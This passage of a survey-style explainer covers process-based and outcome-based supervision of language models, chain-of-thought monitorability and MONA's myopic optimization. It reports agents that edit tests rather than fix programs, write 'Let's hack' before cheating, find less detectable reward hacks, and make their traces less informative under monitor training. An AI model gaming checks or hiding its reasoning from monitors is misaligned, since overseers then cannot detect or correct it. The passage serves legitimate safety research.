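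They measured faithfulness by altering the model's reasoning or its prompt. In one test, they cut the reasoning short after each step and checked whether the model already gave its final answer. The score is higher if the model needs more of its reasoning to reach that answer. In another, they had a model insert a mistake into a random step, continued the reasoning from there, and counted how often the answer changed. They also tested two biases in the prompt, a wrong answer suggested by the user and worked examples whose answer was always A.

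| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one text | Subquestions, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Need for the full reasoning (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to the user's wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Accuracy lost when every example had answer A | 1.2 points | 2.8 points | gained 2.1 points |

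Separate calls were the most faithful but lost about four points of accuracy. In the middle column, isolation and format seem to have different effects. Writing subquestions, even within one text, accounted for most of the increase in sensitivity to mistakes. But that format also made the model more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Only the separate calls resisted wrong suggestions better than a chain of thought did, and they still lost 9.2 points. The model never mentioned either bias in the reasoning that the researchers read, so an overseer could not have found the cause in the text. The gain in the last row is probably noise.

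Separate calls also created their own problem, because the model sometimes generated a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, then repeated it and still got no useful answer.

These results come from one model and four kinds of question, and nobody can observe a model's true reasoning to check the measures. The researchers only prompted the model and did not reward any steps, so the experiment shows how informative written steps are before anyone trains on them. Yu and colleagues, who also cut traces short, followed models through training in their 2026 experiments.

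### A series of small outcomes

How the model arrived at 1996 is a small example of the problem Steven Byrnes raises in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, that each of an AI's printouts is the outcome of hidden computation. Byrnes calls the case for trusting the printouts a hope rather than a plan, because nothing in the arrangement ensures that the printed work is the only important thing going on.

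If the AI thinks for a long time before each printout, training could make that hidden thinking more capable, because the AI gets better marks by planning ahead, inventing strategies and working out how the auditors will judge it. Byrnes worried that an AI with these skills might use a printout as the first step in a plan of its own.

The objection also applies to decompositions. A person who grades a summary of one passage is grading the outcome of whatever GPT-3 did with that passage. Ought had conceded that every neural network is partly outcome-based, so the practical differences are how much a network can do between two judgements and whether anything other than readable text passes from one step to the next.

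Ought had already given a similar reply in a 2022 post, which proposed limiting both "the amount of black-box compute" and the amount of intermediate state that nobody can interpret. Separate calls help with the second limit because only text passes between them, but the first also requires small subtasks. Ought saw this approach as complementary to research on interpreting networks' internals, because the better people are at splitting up tasks, the less they need to rely on such interpretation.

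Byrnes thought Ought might have had such limits in mind. He was open to the argument that a language model cannot do enough thinking in a single pass through its layers to devise and carry out a dangerous plan.

That argument gets weaker as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models can do more without written reasoning when they are better at predicting text, and after some changes to their architecture. A later model may therefore be able to do a lot of unrecorded work within a subtask that was small enough for an earlier one. Designers would have to keep making the subtasks smaller, but a call that gets too little context can miss things, as book summarization has already shown.

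Uesato and colleagues made the separate point that written reasoning doesn't make a method process-based. All their models wrote out their steps, but some learned only from final answers. Among solutions with right answers, 19.8% contained a wrong step when the model had learned from final answers alone, compared with 11.4% when it had imitated worked solutions. The two models got about the same number of final answers wrong. Writing still makes process-based feedback possible, because a person can correct a sentence but not a pattern of activity inside a network. These percentages count errors in the text and don't measure how much the model relied on it.

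### Why researchers began to leave the trace alone

In 2023, OpenAI said that training a model to produce human-endorsed reasoning had a safety benefit. By 2025, many researchers saw a risk in the same practice. Korbak and colleagues warned that process supervision could make a trace a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision. The group included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on Uesato's maths study, and Rohin Shah, who had worked on MONA.

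One argument is that a model rewarded only for its final answer has little incentive to make its reasoning look good, so the reasoning may contain things the model would avoid saying in an answer. Models that cheat on a task have often written phrases such as "Let's hack" first. A second AI system can read the reasoning and flag these cases.

Suppose a coding agent writes that editing a test will be easier than fixing the program, then edits the test. If training penalizes that sentence, the agent can avoid the penalty by fixing the program or by leaving out the sentence. A reward based on the text would be the same in both cases. Korbak and colleagues raise the same concern about rewards for shorter traces, a certain style, a lack of offensive content, or valid steps, the kind of reward used in the work on maths problems.

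In a task decomposition, the text that earns the reward is also the input to the next step. If a model learns to write misleading summaries, the later summaries built from them will contain the misleading content. A model that writes out its reasoning, however, can change a sentence in the trace without changing what it does next.

The argument for keeping traces informative is that they are useful for monitoring. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, describes how agents found more complex and less detectable ways to hack their rewards as reinforcement learning increased, while people still had to look for the hacks by hand. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the trace can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. Researchers have also found that training a model against a monitor can make its trace less informative.

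Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe readable reasoning traces as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy and write that the company already uses them to detect reward hacking. Anthropic has reported accidentally letting its reward function read some traces, a practice that researchers had proposed as a safety measure in 2022. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, collects these reports. The largest error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function and affected three models, Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, before anyone noticed. Redwood criticized Anthropic for not changing its procedures enough after an earlier error with Opus 4.6.

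Leaving the trace out of the reward only partly protects it from the effects of training. The same network usually writes the trace and the answer, so training it to give agreeable answers may also make its reasoning more agreeable. If human raters can read the trace, it may influence how they score the answer. And when developers use traces to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, they may end up favoring models whose traces reveal less.

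### Can training make a trace more informative?

By late 2026, traces seemed to be getting less useful anyway. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text. In its own study, OpenAI expected models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent, though the study relied on two imperfect proxies: how much a model can do without a trace, and how well it can control what it writes in one. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests models before release, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening.

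If traces deteriorate even when nobody rewards their content, withholding such rewards may not be enough to preserve them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards traces for being informative about what the model then does. The stage measures this by mutual information, the average amount by which reading the trace reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. Suppose that, from the prompt alone, an agent is equally likely to ask for permission or to act without it. A trace that always reveals which it will do provides one bit of information, while one that reads the same in both cases provides none.

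This reward requires neither human labels nor a monitor, so it does not directly teach a model to satisfy a monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), two of the researchers, report tests on three models whose traces had become less informative through compression, training against a monitor, or training on synthetic documents. The method made all three easier to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose traces had not been degraded, and made the traces more relevant to the final answers.

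A trace can be informative without being readable, for example if the model uses a private code. The researchers treat legibility as a separate problem. They do not yet know how well the improvements survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring. Their reward depends on the trace, but unlike in earlier process supervision, it can be as high for a clear admission of a bad plan as for a clear statement of a good one.

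### What happens to the advice to supervise process?

The newer warnings concern rewards for reasoning text, and most of Ought's advice was about splitting up tasks. A developer can follow both by rewarding the result of each subtask without rewarding or penalizing the reasoning the model writes within it. In a literature review, for example, the developer could judge whether the model correctly identified a randomized trial without grading the reasoning behind its answer. A monitor could still read that reasoning. Whether this counts as process supervision depends on whether a step means a whole subtask or a single line of reasoning.

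The two pieces of advice conflict when a task does not divide well and nobody can check the result. For example, someone who wants advice on a country's pension age cannot wait forty years to find out whether it was good. If the considerations are too closely connected to split among separate model calls, the reasoning may be the only thing left to judge, and rewarding it may make it less honest. Korbak and colleagues accept that rewarding it could sometimes be worthwhile anyway. They think process supervision might lead models to reason more safely and allow supervision of work that is hard to evaluate. They would let developers give up a little monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment, but consider it far from clear that process supervision could deliver one.

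## Is a good step one that is correct, one that leads to the answer, or one that a person endorses?

A step, whether it is a subtask or a line of reasoning, can be labeled by whether it is correct, whether it leads to success later, or whether an overseer endorses it. For most school arithmetic, the three standards give the same label. In the baker's problem, the line 4×6=24 is true, it usually leads to the right answer of 9, and any teacher would accept it. For other steps the standards give different labels, so two sets of "step labels" can measure quite different things.

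### Is the step correct?

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution and gave them a reference solution for comparison. The instructions defined a major mistake as a step that contains incorrect information, or one after which "it would no longer be possible to reach the correct solution" without undoing it. The second clause covers steps that contain nothing false. If a model starts the baker's problem by writing 4+6=10, the arithmetic is right, but no solution that builds on the 10 will get to 9. So even this rule refers to the answer, but it concerns what is possible from a step rather than what a particular model would do next.

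People apply the rule less consistently to solutions with right answers. For training data, Uesato and colleagues used problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong. After they removed unreliable annotators, pairs of annotators chose the same first mistake 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). For solutions with right answers, annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether all the steps were correct, but kappa was only 0.34. The researchers explain that a wrong answer usually comes from a fairly obvious mistake, while a faulty step in a solution with the right answer can be subtle. One annotator failed a solution because it had a blank line before the answer, although the researchers would have passed it.

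Agents that search the web and use tools also take steps that are hard to classify. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts independently labelled each agent's steps and agreed on 89.1% of them (kappa 0.767).

OpenAI's 2023 dataset, PRM800K, has three labels instead of two. Lightman and colleagues gave labellers the right answer to each problem but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method.

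| Label | Requirements for the step |
|---|---|
| Neutral | correct, reasonable in context, and containing only calculations that are easy to verify |
| Positive | everything required for neutral, plus progress towards the solution |
| Negative | any other step |

These labels combine correctness with other qualities. A true statement that leads nowhere is neutral, and a true calculation that is too complicated to check easily is negative. Ease of checking depends on what a person can follow, so it is partly a matter of endorsement. Whether neutral steps counted as good or bad had little effect on the results. When Lightman and colleagues used their reward model to choose solutions, the chosen solutions were correct for 78.2% of the test problems if neutral steps counted as good and 77.4% if they counted as bad.

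A program can check correctness if the problem and its steps are written in formal logic. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) calls a step z valid if two conditions hold for the problem's starting facts Γ:

Γ and z can both be true, and Γ and "not z" cannot both be true.

For example, if there are 4 trays of 6 rolls, the statement that there are 24 rolls can be true and cannot be false. Checking a step against this definition requires neither a person nor an answer key, but many tasks are hard to translate into logic.

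### Does the right answer follow from it?

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaces the human annotator with repeated attempts to finish the solution. It defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". A language model called the completer continues from the step N times, and a program compares each result with the known answer. Each of these continuations is a rollout. The step then gets one of two labels:

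soft label = (rollouts that reach the right answer) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one rollout reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

Suppose eight rollouts start from the baker's wrong line, 4×6=26. Seven subtract 15 and answer 11, while one corrects the mistake and answers 9. The line's soft label is 1/8 = 0.125, but its hard label is 1, the same as for a correct line.

Taking more samples can make a hard label worse. If each rollout from the wrong line has a 1 in 8 chance of reaching 9, the probability that at least one succeeds is 41% with four rollouts, 66% with eight and 88% with sixteen. Math-Shepherd reports a similar effect on 160 hand-labelled steps. With four rollouts by a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard labels were 86% accurate, but as rollouts were added their accuracy fell, while soft labels moved closer to the human ones. The researchers still trained their process reward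 model (PRM) on hard labels, which were easier to use and produced a verifier of about the same quality.

These labels improved results without humans annotating the steps. Reinforcement learning with rewards from the process reward model (PRM) raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Rewards from an outcome reward model (ORM) raised it to 81.8%.

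*Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) uses rollouts to find the first bad step. The method estimates the chance of success at the start, V₀, and rejects the first step after which the chance falls below (1−τ)V₀. Here τ is the share of the initial chance that a solution may lose. If V₀ is 0.75 and τ is 0.5, the cutoff is 0.375, so the method rejects the baker's wrong line, after which the chance is 0.125. It accepts the earlier steps and leaves the later ones unlabelled. This is much like asking annotators for the first major mistake, except that a step can fail only by lowering the chance of success.

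### How much did the step help?

A step's soft label depends partly on the steps before it. If a model is already likely to solve the baker's problem, it can repeat the question and still have a high chance of reaching 9. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore reward the change in the chance of success:

progress of a step = chance of success after it − chance of success before it

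They measure this chance with a separate model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution. Here are some invented chances of reaching 9 for three provers:

| Prover | Before the first step | After 4×6=24 | After 4×6=26 | Progress of 24 | Progress of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately able | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 | +0.125 | −0.625 |
| Always finds and fixes the mistake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
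| Never solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the moderately able prover can be used to tell the two steps apart. Setlur and colleagues found that a useful prover can be weaker than the model being trained. They also showed that using the model as its own prover adds nothing in reinforcement learning, because a standard algorithm already credits each step with how much it changes the expected final reward.

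Their argument for rewarding progress is also an argument against judging steps by correctness. They want step rewards to help a model find right answers, and to find one a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps. In reinforcement learning, their rewards raised accuracy by more than 6% over an ORM and needed about a fifth to a sixth as many samples. This is good evidence that progress is a useful training signal for problems with known answers. But a step that makes progress can still be incorrect, and someone who wants to learn from the solution, such as a student, may need correct steps.

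### Would an informed person approve of it?

Endorsement has no standard procedure like these. In the simplest version, an overseer rates a proposed step before anyone carries it out, as Hugh does for Christiano's approval-directed agent. If the overseer rates the step after seeing its results, the rating partly reflects how well the step turned out.

An overseer who understands the task will usually reject incorrect steps and favour steps likely to lead to the answer, so endorsement overlaps with the other two standards. But an overseer can also consider whether the method is permissible and whether anyone can follow the reasons for it.

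The second consideration limits which tasks people can supervise this way. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layout. A trainer can reward a system for low power consumption and a small area without knowing how to lay out a chip, but judging each step of the design takes detailed expertise. They argue that process-based methods will not be competitive in general unless people's understanding improves, for example through training, work with experts or help from AI. However, selecting steps that people understand may also produce systems that they understand better.

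Training on worked solutions is a simple way to use endorsement, since a person who writes out a solution shows a method they consider reasonable. PRM800K's labels are less clearly endorsements, because the labellers judged each step mainly on whether it was correct and reasonable. They had no reason to ask, for example, whether the model was allowed to use a piece of information, because it may use everything in a maths problem.

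### Where the standards disagree

| Step | Is it correct? | Does it lead to a good result? | Would an overseer endorse it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baker's 4×6=26 | No | Occasionally | No |
| Repeating that there are 4 trays | Yes | It makes no difference | It is harmless but pointless |
| AlphaGo's move 37 | Nobody could calculate this | Yes | Probably not |
| Inferring an illness from a bank customer's purchases | Yes | Yes, for predicting missed payments | No, if the bank may not use medical information |

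True but useless steps caused problems for Lightman and colleagues. Early in their data collection, labellers chose between several next steps, and the solution continued from one they had approved. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made very slow progress. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) finds the same problem in standard PRMs, which penalize errors but often give good scores to valid steps that a solution doesn't need. It also points out that people find necessity harder to define consistently than correctness.

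Other researchers now measure usefulness separately. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026), a language model uses a rubric to rate a step's validity on one scale and its progress, from substantial to harmful, on another. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* also checks whether a valid step is new, meaning it doesn't follow from logic alone, restate a starting fact or follow from the steps already accepted. In *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a language model labels each step of a solution with the right answer as useful, mechanical, redundant, reversion or error. Only useful steps earn a positive reward, based on their share of all the steps. If the baker's two calculations came with two repetitions of the question, that share would be 2/4 = 0.5.

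Move 37 shows the opposite problem, an effective step that an overseer may not understand. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, and professional commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game might be a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move. Someone judging the move by later success would have rewarded it, but an overseer who had to approve it beforehand would probably have chosen something more familiar. In principle, a Go move is correct if it doesn't turn a winning position into a losing one, but nobody can calculate this so early in a game. An overseer could have endorsed AlphaGo's general method of searching for strong moves without understanding this one, but the step being endorsed would then be much larger than a single move.

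Suppose a bank's AI system works out from a customer's pharmacy purchases that she is seriously ill, and correctly predicts that she will miss loan payments. Rewarding correct steps or accurate predictions would encourage this inference. An overseer could still reject it, even though the reasoning is easy to follow, because the bank is not allowed to use medical information.

### What Uesato and colleagues found

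Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, with 7,118 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. All their methods started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. For process-based feedback, they trained the model to imitate the worked solutions that people had written for the dataset. For outcome-based feedback, they gave the model five worked examples in its prompt and had it write 96 solutions to each problem. They then trained it to imitate the solutions that reached the right answer, and repeated the process for up to five rounds.

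Final-answer error is the share of problems that a model gets wrong. Trace error is, among solutions that reach the right answer, the share with at least one wrong step. Each model wrote 96 solutions per test problem. The first two rows below use the most common answer, and the other rows use an answer that a reward model helped to choose.

| Training | How the solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
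|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating people's solutions | most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating people's solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating people's solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |

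The size of the gap in trace error between the first two models is uncertain. Trace error was 4.8% for imitation and 7.9% for training on final answers when counting only mistakes that both annotators saw, and 18.0% and 31.7% when counting mistakes that either one saw. Imitation had the lower error under both counts.

Uesato and colleagues used the annotators' step labels to train the PRM, not those two models. Because the dataset was small, covering 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, they started from a trained ORM instead of building the PRM from scratch. The PRM had already learned from final answers, so the small difference between the two reward models in the table does not isolate the effect of using step labels instead of outcome labels.

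The ORM's predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on, 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the network finds it easier to recognize a correct step than to work out the answer internally and compare it with the solution's. Choosing solutions with the ORM cut the imitating model's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. The researchers measured trace error only on solutions with right answers, so the ORM must have done more than pick right answers.

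They gave two reasons why this might not happen outside mathematics. An ORM may learn to check steps only if that is easier than predicting the answer directly, which will vary between tasks. An ORM is also less likely to learn that a step is bad in tasks where, unlike in mathematics, bad steps often lead to good results.

Even in mathematics, newer models can reach right answers through bad reasoning. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a human annotator checked 100 solutions with right answers from Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model trained with GRPO. The annotator judged the reasoning valid in 49% and spurious in 36%, and in the remaining 15% the model had corrected its own mistakes. A training method that also rewards agreement between rollouts raised the valid share to 56%. The problems and standards differ from those of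 2022, so the figures are not evidence that reasoning has got worse.

### More human labels, harder problems

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with a stronger model, harder problems from the MATH dataset, and far more human labels, covering 75,000 solutions. For labelling, they favoured solutions that their current process reward model (PRM) scored highly but that had wrong answers, because the PRM must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly. In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first step they marked as negative.

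Each reward model then chose from up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The PRM's choices were right 78.2% of the time and the ORM's 72.4%, while taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. But the two models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment that trained reward models on the same ones. The large PRM provided the labels in place of humans, and step labels again produced the best reward model.

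That smaller experiment also separated what a label is based on from how detailed it is. Every solution got a single label, which in one version recorded whether the final answer was right and in the other whether the large PRM accepted every step. The reward model trained on the second kind of label did noticeably better, probably because the large PRM could reject solutions like the baker's Solution B, in which two wrong lines end in the right answer.

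### Do rollout labels match human judgement?

Rollouts made it practical to collect step labels by the million, but on hard problems these labels often differ from human ones. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels from seven completers with the human labels in PRM800K's test set and found that they matched between 61% and 67% of the time. Larger models did not produce better labels. A 32-billion-parameter general model matched the human labels on 63.1% of steps, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics on 65.5%. The 86% agreement reported in Math-Shepherd came from 160 steps in school problems, while PRM800K consists largely of harder solutions chosen to fool a reward model.

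Rollout labels can be wrong in two ways. A wrong step gets a good label if the completer repairs it, and a correct step gets a bad label if the completer makes an error later. *SCAN* (2025) attributes most of these mistakes to the limits of the completer. A better completer makes fewer errors after a correct step, but it also repairs more wrong steps.

To deal with the repairs, Xie and colleagues had a language model read each successful rollout and count it as a failure if it explicitly corrected the step under test. In the baker's example, the one rollout that recalculated 4×6 would count as a failure, and the hard label for 4×6=26 would fall from 1 to 0. Agreement with the human labels rose to 67–71%. The filter would still miss a rollout that wrote 26−15=9, because it never explicitly corrects the 26.

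*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) compares PRMs trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from rollouts, human judgement or AI judgement. It uses two tests. On ProcessBench, a PRM has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there isn't one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them, so a PRM that approves everything scores zero. In the best-of-8 test, the PRM picks one of eight solutions and is scored only on whether that solution's final answer is correct.

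| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The tests rank the three sources in opposite orders. Human labels were best for finding wrong steps, despite less than a third as much data, but worst for picking right answers. The differences in the last column are small, and none of these PRMs did better than simply choosing the most common answer, which was right 66.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the many solutions that reach right answers through faulty steps. A PRM that gives such a solution a low score is correct, but may do worse on the best-of-8 test as a result.

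The PRM trained on PRM800K located the error in an average of 38.2% of ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong steps, compared with 3.8% for one trained on the public Math-Shepherd data. Several published PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Although these models scored every step, their scores depended largely on the outcome.

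Zhang and colleagues conclude that a PRM trained on rollout labels is closer to a value model, which predicts the chance of eventual success, than to a model that judges whether the current step is correct. A 2026 survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describes rollout labels as "anchored to the final target". This distinction affects how to combine the step scores into one score for the whole solution. Multiplying them makes sense if each is the probability that one step is correct, but if each already predicts the final result, multiplying counts the same prediction several times. Using only the last score worked better for PRMs trained on rollouts.

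Rollouts can still be useful as a check on another judge. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions on which the rollouts and a language-model judge agreed about where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on a larger set filtered this way scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in the best-of-8 test, better than all three versions in the table. For the rollout labels, counting a step as wrong only when all eight rollouts failed worked better than any stricter cutoff. That rule accepts the baker's 4×6=26, but a stricter one would also reject correct steps on problems that the completer often fails to solve.

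Whether rollout labels are inaccurate depends on what they are meant to measure. Xie and colleagues hold that correctness is a property of the step and should not change with the completer. Setlur and colleagues choose their prover deliberately because the scores depend on it. For example, a soft label of 0.125 may accurately estimate how often one model recovers from writing 4×6=26 but be a poor measure of whether that step is correct.

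### Learning to judge steps from outcomes alone

Uesato and colleagues' ORM learned to recognize correct steps as a side effect of predicting final answers. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a training method called TIPS. They give a language model a problem and somebody else's solution. The model reasons about the solution in writing, labels each step valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the solution succeeds. Its reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of how it labeled the steps.

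If the model is given Solution C of the baker's problem, where 24−15=8, it can earn the reward by detecting the faulty subtraction and predicting failure. GRPO then reinforces everything the model wrote, including the reasoning and the labels. On a solution like B, detecting the false 26 could lead the model to predict failure incorrectly and lose the reward. The method therefore works best when wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers.

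| Model | Labels used in training | ProcessBench (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | none | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | none | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SCAN | rollouts | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct as an implicit PRM | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | human step labels | 56.5 |

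The last row uses an older model, so it doesn't show that models learn to judge steps better from outcomes than from people. The comparison with the implicit PRM is fairer, because both methods start from the same model and use only outcomes for training. TIPS did far better with about a sixtieth of the data. Much of its advantage seems to come from written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had the model label steps without reasoning first, training improved its ProcessBench score by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it reasoned.

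They also derived a lower limit on how much the reasoning must reveal about the steps. In bits, it is at least

(uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning) − (uncertainty due to prediction errors) − (uncertainty about the outcome that remains once every step label is known)

Suppose the model starts with 0.9 bits of uncertainty about whether the answer is right, and its predictions after reasoning are wrong 5% of the time, which accounts for about 0.29 bits. In mathematics, knowing which steps are valid nearly settles whether the answer is right. If that knowledge would leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the reasoning must contain at least 0.51 bits of information about the steps (0.9 − 0.29 − 0.1). If it would leave 0.6 bits, the minimum falls to 0.01 bits. The reasoning may still contain more than that, but good outcome predictions no longer require it.

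Agents are closer to the second case. An agent can fail because it never ran a necessary search, even if each action it took was reasonable. On *AgentProcessBench*, TIPS raised the share of trajectories in which Qwen3-4B-Thinking correctly located the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%, a much smaller gain than in mathematics. Results also depended on the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its ability to find wrong steps peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suggest it had learned a shortcut for predicting failure without properly checking the steps.

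TIPS is hard to classify by its training signal alone. Its rewards come only from outcomes, but the trained model judges whether each step is valid given the steps before it. TIPS and Math-Shepherd both need only final answers to start with. However, using TIPS's judgements to train another model would reward steps that appear correct, while using Math-Shepherd's labels would reward steps from which a completer went on to reach the correct answer.

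## Does process supervision require a short optimization horizon?

A developer who scores every step can reinforce each one for its own score alone (a short horizon) or also for the scores of later steps. Both options are process-based under Uesato and colleagues' 2022 definition, which requires only that every step be supervised. But Holden Karnofsky and the Google DeepMind researchers who developed MONA consider the short horizon an essential part of the method.

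### From the whole future to a single step

The return from a step is its own reward plus all later rewards, discounted by γ. Farquhar and colleagues describe ordinary reinforcement learning as a search for the policy that takes the action with the highest expected return at each step i:

maximize rᵢ + E[γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … + γ^(T−i) × r_T]

Here rᵢ is the reward for step i, T is the last step, and E is the average over everything that might happen after the action. Myopic optimization keeps only the first term, rᵢ, as if γ were 0.

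Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer scores the tests for correctness, and the program's score is the share of those tests that it passes. With invented scores, the agent's choice looks like this:

| Kind of tests | Score for the tests | Later score for the program | Return with γ=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Easy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

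Suppose easy tests earn a reward of 0.8 immediately and 1.0 at the next step, while thorough tests earn 0.9 and then 0.5. An agent trained on the full return learns to write easy tests, because they earn 1.8 in total and thorough tests earn 1.4. A myopic agent is trained only on the immediate reward, so it learns to write thorough tests. Discounting the later reward would have the same effect only if the discount factor γ were below 0.2, the point at which 0.9 + 0.5γ equals 0.8 + 1.0γ.

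The myopic agent behaves well here only because thorough tests score slightly higher than easy ones. If easy tests scored 0.95, it would write those instead. Farquhar and colleagues call it single-step reward hacking when one undesired action gets a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent needs at least two steps to get the high return. Myopic optimization removes the incentive only for the multi-step kind.

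It also removes the incentive to prepare. An agent that books a trip would gain nothing from looking up the visa rules first if the only reward came with the booking. MONA therefore adds approval, an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Write Iᵢ for the immediate reward and Aᵢ for the approval:

maximize Iᵢ + Aᵢ

All the foresight now comes from the overseer.

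The capability such an agent can reach depends on the approval it receives. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval always equals the best return still available after the action, the myopic agent performs as well as an agent trained on the full return. If the approval equals the return a particular expert would get after the action, the agent does at least as well as that expert. At each step it takes the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, and it then improves on the expert again at the next step. An agent that only imitated the expert would not make these improvements.

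There is also a version between the two extremes, in which the agent optimizes over M steps. Counting M as in the experiments, where M=1 is MONA, the agent will

maximize E[Iᵢ + γIᵢ₊₁ + … + γ^(M−1) × I_k + A_k]

where k = i+M−1 is the last step within the horizon. A discount reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, whereas M sets a cutoff. With γ=0.5 and no cutoff, the first four rewards have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. With γ=1 and M=2, the weights are 1, 1, 0 and 0.

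When M is more than 1, rewards beyond the cutoff can still affect an action indirectly. With M=2, the agent learns its first action from the first two rewards, but the second reward depends on its second action, which it learns from the second and third rewards. A longer horizon does not always produce a higher return. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that optimizes one step ahead earns 91 in total and one that optimizes two steps ahead earns −91, because the path with the higher reward over two steps has much lower rewards afterward.

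### Four combinations

A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post about MONA asked whether the method simply meant using process-based feedback without outcome-based feedback. Rohin Shah replied that it also meant not passing rewards back in time, which he called "a semi-orthogonal axis", since a developer can use process-based feedback and still pass rewards back. The two choices are not fully independent. If the only reward comes at the end and training does not pass it back, the steps before the last receive no training signal.

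| | Later steps' rewards count | Only the step's own reward counts |
|---|---|---|
| A score for each step | the process version of GRPO | PRM-RL |
| A score for the final result | the outcome version of GRPO | choosing each step by its predicted chance of a right answer |

In *DeepSeekMath*, the process version of GRPO, which adds later steps' scores to a token's credit, worked better than the outcome version. But its reward model learned from labels that Math-Shepherd's method derives from final answers, so the feedback was process-based only in that each step had a score. A developer could use human labels instead without changing how GRPO adds up the scores.

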